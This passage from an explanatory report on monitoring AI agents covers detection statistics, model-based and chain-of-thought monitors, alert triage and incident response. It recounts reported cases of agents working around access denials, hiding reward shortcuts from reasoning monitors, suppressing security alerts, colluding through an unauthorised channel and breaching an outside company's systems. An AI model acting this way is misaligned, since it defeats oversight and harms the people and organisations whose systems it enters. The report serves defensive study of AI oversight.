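Suppose an intruder uses the maintenance agent's access to copy a few hundred extra customer records a day. No single day stands out, but the days together do. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up weak evidence from one day to the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log[f1(x)/f0(x)]), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

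Here t is the day and x is that day's measurement, such as the number of customer records the agent read. f0(x) is the probability of that measurement if the agent is behaving normally, and f1(x) is its probability if misuse is under way (for continuous measurements, both are probability densities). The logarithm is natural. S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero, and h is the threshold.

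If the day's count is more likely under misuse than under normal behaviour, the ratio is above one, its logarithm is positive and the total rises; otherwise the total does not rise. Taking the maximum with zero prevents the total from falling far below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay the detection of later misuse.

Say the agent normally reads 10,000 records a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the intruder adds 447. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, the first four days might look like this:

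| Day | Records read | log[f1(x)/f0(x)] | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 10,600 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 9,800 | −0.19 | 0.33 |

The detection delay, the time from the start of misuse to its discovery, depends on how fast S climbs. Once misuse has begun, the average daily value of log[f1(x)/f0(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures the information each day supplies, in nats. For a normal distribution, D is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so here it is 0.447²/2, or 0.1 nats a day. S therefore rises by about 0.1 a day and reaches the threshold h after roughly h/0.1 days.

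The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the standard bound: the mean time between false alarms is at least e to the power h. To guarantee at least 1,000 days between them, the company sets h to ln(1,000), which is about 6.9. The delay follows:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms)/D = ln(1,000)/0.1 ≈ 69 days.

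By then the intruder has copied about 31,000 extra records. That is slow, but raising an alarm whenever a single day's count passed 13,090 would be much slower. That rule would also give a false alarm about once in 1,000 days, but it would take around 240 days on average to detect the same intruder.

Lorden showed in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a shorter worst-case average delay than this ratio, which CUSUM attains. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he measured false alarms by the mean time until one occurs. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a detector must gather ln(mean time between false alarms) nats of evidence before it stops, and each observation supplies only D nats.

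1,000 days is still some way from the limit, and the 69-day delay is a cautious figure. The bound on false alarms is loose, so a threshold of 6.9 would produce them far less often than once in 1,000 days. If the company used simulation to find the threshold that gives exactly one false alarm in 1,000 days, the average delay in this example would fall to roughly 37 days.

Faint misuse is the hardest to find. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out that delay is inversely proportional to D. If the intruder copied twice as many extra records a day, D would rise fourfold and the delay would fall to about 17 days. The tolerance for false alarms matters less, because the delay depends on its logarithm. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 23 days.

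The calculation assumes that the company knows both f0 and f1, that each day's count is independent of the others, and that the misuse starts at a definite point and continues at a steady level. Real intruders may vary their pace. A company also rarely knows in advance what misuse will look like, although it can run several detectors with different guesses for f1.

For an agent, f0 is the least reliable of these assumptions. Every change of model or task may alter the distribution of normal behaviour, and then the company has to re-estimate f0 and restart the total from zero. A company that switches models every two months would, on average, reset the detector before it raised the alarm. CUSUM suits measures that should stay stable across models, such as the volume of data leaving the network.

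### A model that reads the transcript

The newest method gives an AI model the transcript, a description of the task and a description of the conduct to look for. The model usually returns a score, a category and a written explanation. Unlike a rule or a baseline, it can take the purpose of an action into account. For example, it might flag the merging of two customer records as a mistake because the birth dates are 30 years apart, even though the names and addresses match.

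The time and expense of running a model limit its use as a monitor. In Canale's simulation, checking an event against a list of rules took about a microsecond, while a model needed between 0.9 and 6 seconds for each alert. Charnock and colleagues note that AI developers often run cheap monitors on everything and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. The step that sorts activity by risk then becomes a weak point, because a dangerous session that looks routine goes to the weaker monitor.

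Models used as monitors typically fail by accepting an innocent explanation. METR's tests found that monitors often picked up activity unrelated to the agent's task but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. Canale used models to filter alerts raised by other methods. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but they also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. They dismissed more attacks when the attacker could write some of the text the models read.

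Canale got better results by restricting what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if it was highly confident. The whole system then detected 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks that the policy left to it. In a second set of simulations, it wrongly closed four. Detection fell to 17% on types of attack that Canale had not used to tune the system, mostly because the rules and baselines in the earlier stages missed those attacks and never passed them to the model.

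### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a model-based monitor in daily use on its own staff's coding agents. These agents can enter some company systems and read the code and documentation of their own safeguards, and in some cases they can try to alter those safeguards. Tarre (2026) summarises the report in detail in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

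The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, at that time one of OpenAI's most capable models. It receives the full session: messages from the user and the developer, the agent's replies, its chain of thought, its tool calls and what the tools returned. It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI wants to shorten this delay and perhaps eventually check actions before agents carry them out.

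OpenAI reserves the highest severity level for rare and serious cases, such as an agent coherently scheming against the company. In five months the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions, and no real session reached that level. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, many of them tests by OpenAI staff. Even counting these tests, moderate cases made up at most one session in 20,000. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them.

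In one case, an agent that received an "access denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied. OpenAI found that the wording of its standing instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. OpenAI says its models can be too eager to get past restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, and that it has seen no sign of motives beyond the assigned task.

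How reassuring these figures are depends on what the monitor missed, which OpenAI says it cannot yet measure confidently on real traffic. Its best evidence is that the monitor flagged every incident employees had separately reported, plus others they had not. This is a limited test, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and anything a busy engineer notices is probably easy for a monitor to catch.

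OpenAI monitored more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and the remainder came mainly from custom or local set-ups. Since 0.1% of 20 million sessions is 20,000, the unexamined sessions could still outnumber the moderate alerts many times over. The percentage also covers only the traffic that OpenAI counted as coding work, so it is of little use without a list of the activity excluded. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations a few months after the post appeared, and its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on those evaluations. OpenAI then extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluation runs in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

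### Chain of thought as evidence

OpenAI's monitor reads the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and there is good evidence that this helps. In the tests reported in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents received a main task and a hidden side task, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. METR described only the main task to the monitors. It set each monitor's threshold so that its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, was 5%.

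When monitors could see only GPT-5's actions and outputs, they caught an average of 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task. This rose to 80% when they could also read its reasoning. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR suggests that this may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors already caught the model very often without them.

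METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and did not train or carefully prompt the agents to hide their behaviour. Many behaved very suspiciously, and some older models openly discussed the side task in their output. Agents better at concealment might have escaped detection more often. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that monitors did far worse when they saw only actions and outputs, and that models became easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything.

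A model's written reasoning is useful evidence only while training gives the model no reason to disguise it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures for what can happen otherwise. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

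During training, the model used 61% fewer terms related to shortcuts, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's use of shortcut-related terms stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop.

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the model was getting worse. According to passages from the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google therefore avoids training models directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Companies that run agents on someone else's model have a milder version of the problem, because they can't easily check how the developer trained the model and so can't know how far to trust its reasoning.

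Such pressure can arise by accident. Charnock and colleagues report that, because of a technical error, Anthropic based rewards partly on the contents of a model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. They also cite findings that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without a chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes in one. Mowshowitz reads Google's results as showing that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring of it when motivated to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Hard tasks may therefore remain easier to monitor for a while than simple ones that a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

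An incriminating chain of thought is strong evidence, because a model has little reason to write down a harmful plan it doesn't have. An innocent one is weaker evidence, and its value may decline as models gain more control over what they write. A monitor should be able to raise its score because of the reasoning, but innocent reasoning should not cancel an alert about a harmful action, such as the maintenance agent deleting 40,000 records.

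### Whether a model should monitor its own kind

OpenAI used its newest model to monitor agents built on its own models, and readers of its post objected. Companies monitor agents because they don't fully trust the models, so a monitor built on the same model may be no more trustworthy. If a model began to scheme, it might not report copies of itself.

A member of OpenAI's team replied that collusion was a real concern and that the company needed to watch for it and measure it. But OpenAI thought it best for now to rely mainly on its most powerful models, because the misconduct it had seen came from an excessive drive to complete tasks. It also checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

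METR's results support the preference for powerful monitors. More capable monitors caught more, and agents evaded detection more often when they were more capable than the model watching them. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, so the 80% average came from monitors that shared a developer with the agent. These monitors evidently did not cover for the agent on a large scale. This is weak evidence about a model with a settled goal of its own, because METR had instructed the agents to carry out the side tasks.

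Adding older models is also reasonable. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, GPT-4o effectively monitored o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its chain of thought. But older models from the same company may share training data and methods with newer ones, so they are only partly independent.

For most companies, a monitor that shares the agent's blind spots is a more immediate danger than one that colludes with it. A monitor that runs on the same model as the maintenance agent may misread the same records, as might a second copy of the agent asked to approve a merge. A model from another developer is less likely to make the same mistake, but the company would have to send it the transcripts.

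### The privacy cost of transcripts

Those transcripts contain whatever the agent has read. If each of the maintenance agent's 200 daily sessions covers 500 customers, full transcripts hold 100,000 customer records a day. Keeping them for 90 days builds up nine million records, many of them duplicates, in a store that security staff, investigators and perhaps an outside supplier can open. This store is a second customer database, with much broader access than the agent's limit of 500 records at a time allows.

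Some of the information in transcripts is more sensitive than the source data. An agent's reasoning may include inferences that no database field holds, for example that two customers are father and son, or that an employee's absences suggest an illness. Users also paste passwords into their requests. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens searched support cases for that kind of material, and a store of transcripts would have been just as useful to them.

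Monitoring a coding agent also reduces employees' privacy, because its sessions include their questions, mistakes and complaints. Tarre reports that OpenAI addresses this by having the monitor read every session but pass only the apparently problematic ones to humans. This limits how much colleagues see, but not how much the company stores, and a stranger may still read an employee's session if it triggers a false alarm.

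Deleting transcripts quickly would protect everyone in them, but investigators need old logs when misuse comes to light late. If an intruder goes undetected for 69 days, a 30-day limit will already have erased most of the evidence. One compromise is for the company to run the monitor on the full transcript, then replace customers' details with record numbers before storing it, keeping complete copies only of flagged sessions. Investigators could still see which records the agent touched, and could look up the details in the database if they had a reason to. However, the company could not later run a better monitor over complete copies of the unflagged sessions, which would matter most for those the first monitor wrongly passed.

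## From an alert to an intervention

A monitor's flag means only that a session may contain misuse. Someone has to find out whether it does and decide what to do, often while the agent is still working. The maintenance agent starts a new session about every seven minutes, so if a flag goes unread for eight hours overnight, the agent can run more than 60 further sessions with the same fault.

### The steps after a flag

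The session in which the agent merged the customer records of 40 fathers with those of their sons ended at 07:06. Suppose the monitor flags it at 07:15 because the birth dates in each merged pair are decades apart.

An alert first goes through automatic triage. A program collects the transcript, the task, the database's own list of changes and any earlier flags on the same agent. A second monitor, usually slower and more capable than the first, scores the case again, and the program then closes the flag, queues it or pages someone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI uses probes that examine patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewers that assess conversations and tool use, and investigative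 agents that analyse transcripts and system records.

At 07:20 the on-call analyst opens the case, compares the merged records with the originals and confirms that the flag is correct. Every session runs on the same model and instructions, so pausing only one would achieve little. The incident lead therefore pauses all merging and lets the agent's other jobs continue.

An engineer stops the running sessions and withdraws their tokens, along with any credentials the agent has created or copied. An investigator then saves the transcripts and database logs before anyone repairs the records, because repairs and resets destroy evidence. Finally, the lead tells the people responsible for the customer data and the employee who approved the merges. The law also sets deadlines for reporting some incidents to authorities.

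The company might assign the steps like this:

| Step | Owner | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic triage | Team that runs the monitor | 2 minutes | The flag goes straight to the analyst |
| Human review | Analyst on call | 30 minutes from the page | The system pauses the agent |
| Decision on how much to stop | Incident lead on call | 15 minutes after the review | The pause covers all the agent's sessions |
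| Pause and withdrawal of credentials | Engineer on call | 5 minutes after the decision | The issuing service refuses the agent new tokens |
| Preservation of evidence | Security investigator | Before any repair or reset | Repairs wait |
| Internal notification | Incident lead | 1 hour after the decision | A deputy sends the notice |

The time limits are illustrative, and suitable values depend on how fast the agent can do damage. The default actions in the last column matter more, because without them the agent can carry on whenever the analyst is asleep or busy.

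### Actions that need a blocking check

A 30-minute review cannot stop what an agent has already done in a six-minute session. That is acceptable for the merges, because the company can reverse them. Permanent deletion, payments, messages to customers and transfers of data outside the company need a blocking check.

Reading a password belongs on the same list, although it changes nothing in the system. Once the password is in the agent's transcript, where someone may have copied it, the company cannot undo the exposure and can only replace the password everywhere it works. Creating an account or widening a permission is easy to reverse once someone knows about it, but before then the agent can use the new access to take actions that are not easy to reverse.

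Changes to logs, alerts and monitors also need a blocking check, since they can prevent every later step. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* relays a report by The Verge that another OpenAI agent suppressed automatic alerts to the company's security team. The agent justified this by citing an earlier instruction not to send the team Slack messages. An agent should have no control over the route its alerts take. The company can also send a harmless test alert down that route every few minutes and investigate if one fails to arrive.

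OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a blocking check called auto-review. When an agent proposes an action that requires elevated permissions, another model examines it first and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Limiting the check to those actions keeps the delay small, but it works only if someone has classified the permissions correctly.

### Why most flags are false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents run 10 million sessions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

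The share of flags that are real is

P = bc / [bc + (1 − b)f],

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of all sessions that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. Here b is one in a million and P is about 0.09%, or one flag in 1,100. A perfect catch rate would raise P only to 0.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 0.9%.

Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson considered a system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

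A second stage of triage makes the flags manageable. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 9 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Kept by the second stage | 8.1 | About 100 | 1 in 13 |

People now have about 108 flags to examine, of which about 8 are real. But the second stage also discards, on average, 0.9 of the 9 harmful sessions that the first stage caught. Together with the one that the first stage missed, the system misses 1.9 of the 10 harmful sessions, so its overall catch rate falls from 90% to 81%.

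The loss could easily be larger. If the second stage dismissed real cases as often as Canale's models did, only five or six of the nine true flags would remain. A session that is hard for the first monitor to classify because it looks innocent may well look innocent to the second.

If the second stage dismisses the real case, checking a sample of the dismissed flags will probably not reveal it. The stage discards about 9,900 flags, so a random 500 of them would have about a 5% chance of including that case. To measure how often it misses harmful sessions, the company needs to plant known ones and count how many reach an analyst.

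### How many flags people can review

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the 10,009 flags from the first stage take 1,668 hours, or about 42 weeks for one full-time analyst. The 108 that survive the second stage take 18 hours. A more lenient second stage that kept 99% of true flags and 5% of false ones would send people about 509 flags. Reviewing them would take 67 more hours and catch, on average, 0.8 more harmful sessions, which is worth the time where one such session could destroy a customer database.

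Response times depend on whether analysts have spare capacity. An analyst who handles six flags an hour clears 48 in an eight-hour shift. If 60 arrive every day, the backlog grows by 12 a day, and after 30 days a new flag waits more than a week. A written 30-minute limit has no effect unless the company hires more analysts, improves the triage or has the most severe flags reviewed first.

A single agent poses the opposite problem. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the maintenance agent's 73,000 yearly sessions produce 73 false flags, or between one and two a week, which one employee can easily review. But if only one session in a million is harmful, that employee could work for more than a decade without seeing a real case, and would probably come to expect every flag to be false. Some of the roughly seven moderate alerts a day from OpenAI's coding monitor are staff tests, which give reviewers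 some practice at finding something.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck went looking for the answers elsewhere.

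OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. It contains most of the signals and decisions below.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel between agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | Staff on call advised that the run need not stop |
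| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of a shared internal service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weakness | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI did not intervene |
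| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked the test entirely and began wider containment |

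The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

The delay of five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stops harmed OpenAI itself. At 14:43, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They later gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. A rule requiring the runs to be paused within an hour of the alert would have stopped the agents before they reached the secrets.

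Stopping everything then took another ten days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it found another little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. To stop an agent quickly, a company has to know where every copy is running.

### Four separate failures

OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs but did not run them on these tests. The monitors would have had plenty of evidence to flag, because some agents wrote openly that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and then continued. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A later replay, reported in The Tribune, produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before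 they breached Hugging Face.

Those estimates are somewhat optimistic. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the replay tests them on a case they had been adjusted to catch. The estimates also assume that a page would have led someone to stop the run, which did not happen on 27 June.

The alert that day was real. OpenAI's staff investigated it, found its source and judged the activity tolerable. The technical report doesn't give their reasons, but this mistake is easy to make in a cybersecurity test, where agents are supposed to behave like attackers. An analyst who asks whether the task explains the activity will nearly always find that it does, so it would be better to ask whether the agent has gone beyond its assigned systems. US agencies take a similar approach in voluntary guidance of 16 October, which The Vanguard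 USA also describes. They define a control incident partly by whether agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set.

A third failure was in communication. The team that saw the unauthorised messages in May had information that would have changed the meaning of the alerts on 27 June and 5 July. The leaders responding on 5 July didn't understand that agents were cooperating, so they treated the problem largely as a security flaw in one service. After they fixed the flaw, the tests resumed with agents that had already learned to cooperate and get around restrictions, and within about a day agents had found another way out.

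Shared credentials made the other failures worse. Many research workloads used the same login to the internal service, which let agents leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. They later used that login as a starting point for gaining administrator control. Sharing also makes it harder to intervene against one suspect agent, because a company cannot withdraw its login without cutting off every other agent that uses it. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads after 5 July, which was a sound repair, but the agents no longer depended on the login by then.

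### Would the production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the behaviour, though the evidence for this varies in strength. Its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the models' high-risk responses in ExploitGym, but the test requires the kind of work those filters are meant to stop. Flagging that work therefore doesn't show that the filters could tell an authorised attack on a practice target from an unauthorised one on Hugging Face.

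The results for auto-review are more relevant because it examines individual actions. In preliminary experiments on a set of sessions from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. These results all come from OpenAI's own experiments after the incident, but they suggest that the company could have kept some safeguards on without spoiling the test. For example, it could have let agents attack the practice targets and blocked actions against anything else.

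### What later reporting changes

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the signals from May and June or the alert of 5 July. The August report included these and added that Hugging Face had announced the breach three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the missed signals when the report came out.

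In September, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, reported evidence of earlier contact with Hugging Face. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site from 13 May, nearly two months before the breach. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched that of OpenAI's agents, though nobody found evidence that this early probing succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report does describe an agent using one exposed credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further.

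According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story reprinted by DT Next, two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule, and the employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The emails warned about missing monitors and did not report the activity seen in May, so news of that activity may still not have reached executives. If so, better escalation would have solved only part of the problem, because executives had already heard about the monitoring gap and left it open.

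The full extent of the agents' activity may still be unknown. Outsiders have identified further incidents, including one affecting RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with that case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of their models' role only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found it.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Models in the class of its newer Astra must be monitored whenever they use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings. The company also believes it should now train such models without live internet access. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging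 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

The new response rules set two 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together, the limits allow about an hour before a pause. Under the second rule, staff who are still unsure are expected to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June they could let the run continue after only partly understanding an alert.

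OpenAI is also building tools to halt all work of a given type across the company, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. For severe cases, it eventually wants a shutdown that needs no human decision.

A case in September tested the system better than any replay because it was new. A model found a way to reach the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to The Tribune, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen the safeguards. One quick detection is little evidence of how many cases the monitors miss. The monitors also rely heavily on models revealing their intentions, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's chain of thought can reveal about misbehaviour.

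### Who may stop an agent

Whoever receives a severe alert should be able to pause the agent without asking permission, because finding a manager at night can take longer than the agent needs to finish what it is doing. Responders paged at OpenAI can now end the experiments involved, and the company is specifying who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Someone other than the engineer who fixed the fault should decide whether to restart the agent. An engineer who has fixed one fault is likely to think the problem is solved, as OpenAI's staff did before the tests resumed on 7 July. A second person can ask whether anyone has explained the agent's behavior and whether the repair would stop it from trying another route. For the maintenance agent, the company might require both the incident lead and the owner of the customer data to agree before merging resumes.

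Neither person should report to a manager whose deadline the pause threatens. The executives in the New York Times account were responsible for releasing models on time, which gave them a reason to find the risk acceptable. The company also has to protect analysts who pause an agent in good faith and turn out to be wrong, because after one or two reprimands, analysts will look for reasons to let agents continue.

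Employees who use an agent should be able to stop their own sessions, since they may notice a mistake before any monitor does. Automatic pauses suit cases where damage would spread faster than a person could respond. However, an attacker who can plant suspicious text where an agent will read it may be able to shut the agent down. The company can limit this risk by letting the monitoring system pause single sessions on its own but requiring either a person or several independent flags to stop every copy of the agent.

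### What a wrongful stop costs

Suppose p is the probability that a flag is real, H is the harm a pause would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of pausing an innocent agent. A pause is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, or H/C > (1 − p)/p.

For the 108 flags that survive the second stage, the ratio on the right is about 12, so the company should pause the agent if the harm would be more than 12 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. For first-stage flags, the harm would have to be about 1,100 times as bad. Pausing automatically on every first-stage flag therefore makes sense only where a pause causes almost no disruption or the harm would be enormous.

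Pausing the maintenance agent for 30 minutes delays about four sessions and leaves some duplicate records in the database until later in the morning. Losing the customer table would do far more than 12 times as much harm. In other jobs, a sudden stop can itself do damage. An agent interrupted while moving accounts between two systems may leave some customers in both and others in neither, and one interrupted while installing an urgent security patch may leave half the servers exposed. Engineers can reduce C by giving each job points at which it can stop safely, or by withdrawing the agent's permission to write but not its permission to read.

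OpenAI's experience shows how much disruption a late stop can add. Its cybersecurity tests resumed two days after the alert of 5 July, so a similar pause on 27 June might have delayed testing by a few days. After the breach, the company locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It described the cost and research delays as significant. This comparison benefits from hindsight, because the staff on call could not know which alert would matter, and stopping for every similar alert would also have interrupted many harmless tests. But even ten unnecessary two-day pauses would have taken 20 days, while the largest training run was still on hold more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done.

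## Who must report what, and when

The incident lead has notified the owners of the customer data and the employee who approved the merges. The company now has to decide whether it must also report the incident to anyone outside.

Several parties, with widely different duties, may each have partial information about what happened. The maintenance agent may detect that it went beyond its task, an employee or a second agent may have seen it, and the company that runs the agent has the logs. The model's developer is best placed to find out whether the same fault affects other customers, but it may never hear of the first case.

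| Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US clearance holder, about themselves | Foreign travel and contacts, arrests, serious debts | Security office | Before foreign travel; otherwise as soon as possible | Loss of clearance |
| US clearance holder, about a colleague | Conduct that casts doubt on the colleague's reliability | Security office | No fixed number of days | Loss of clearance |
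| AI agent, about itself or another agent | Rogue behaviour, under Anthropic's constitution | The people it works for | None | None |
| Company running a high-risk AI system in the EU | A serious incident | The system's provider, then the authorities | Immediately | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Developer of a frontier model, under US state laws | A critical safety incident | A state agency | 72 hours or 15 days | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in two states |

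### People who hold security clearances

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, applies to everyone in the US who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive government post. They must get approval before private foreign travel and report close or continuing contact with foreign nationals. People cleared to the Secret level must also report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. People cleared to the Top Secret level must report all of this, plus foreign bank accounts, marriages, new cohabitants and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

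The directive also requires clearance holders to report one another. Reportable behavior includes unwillingness to follow security rules, unexplained wealth, drug misuse, criminal conduct, misuse of government computer systems, and anything else that raises doubt about whether a colleague should keep their clearance. Reports go to the security office of the agency or contractor. Anyone who fails to report can lose their own clearance, and often their job with it.

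These duties work only if people are willing to carry them out. Some colleagues of Jack Teixeira, the airman who leaked classified documents, did not report what they had seen. Reporting duties can also discourage people from doing what they would have to report. For example, someone who must report treatment for a drinking problem has a reason to avoid treatment.

Most of the self-reporting list has no counterpart for an agent because it covers events in a person's life that may come before misuse. Only the triggers about conduct at work, which are breaking security rules and misusing systems, also apply to agents.

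### What developers ask of their models

For an agent, the nearest equivalent to the directive is the developer's document describing how its models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 explicitly asks Claude to stop any rogue behaviour it discovers in itself, and to report rogue behaviour by itself or another AI to its "principals" without waiting to be asked. These principals are Anthropic, the user and the company that deploys the model. Rogue behaviour means acting in ways that humans cannot correct or control. An honest mistake, such as deleting 40,000 records wrongly classed as duplicates, would fall under the document's general demands for honesty instead.

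The constitution also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic thinks Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. An agent that found its operator hiding an incident from a regulator could object or refuse to help, but could not alert the regulator.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 relies on broader values. It puts faithfulness to human intent first and also lists honesty and transparency, all subject to human oversight. A 2025 version gave agents more specific instructions to stay within an agreed scope, communicate side effects, and notify the user of any hazard they uncovered rather than intervene on their own.

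Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, focuses on preventing violations. It ranks human control above finishing a task and tells models to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

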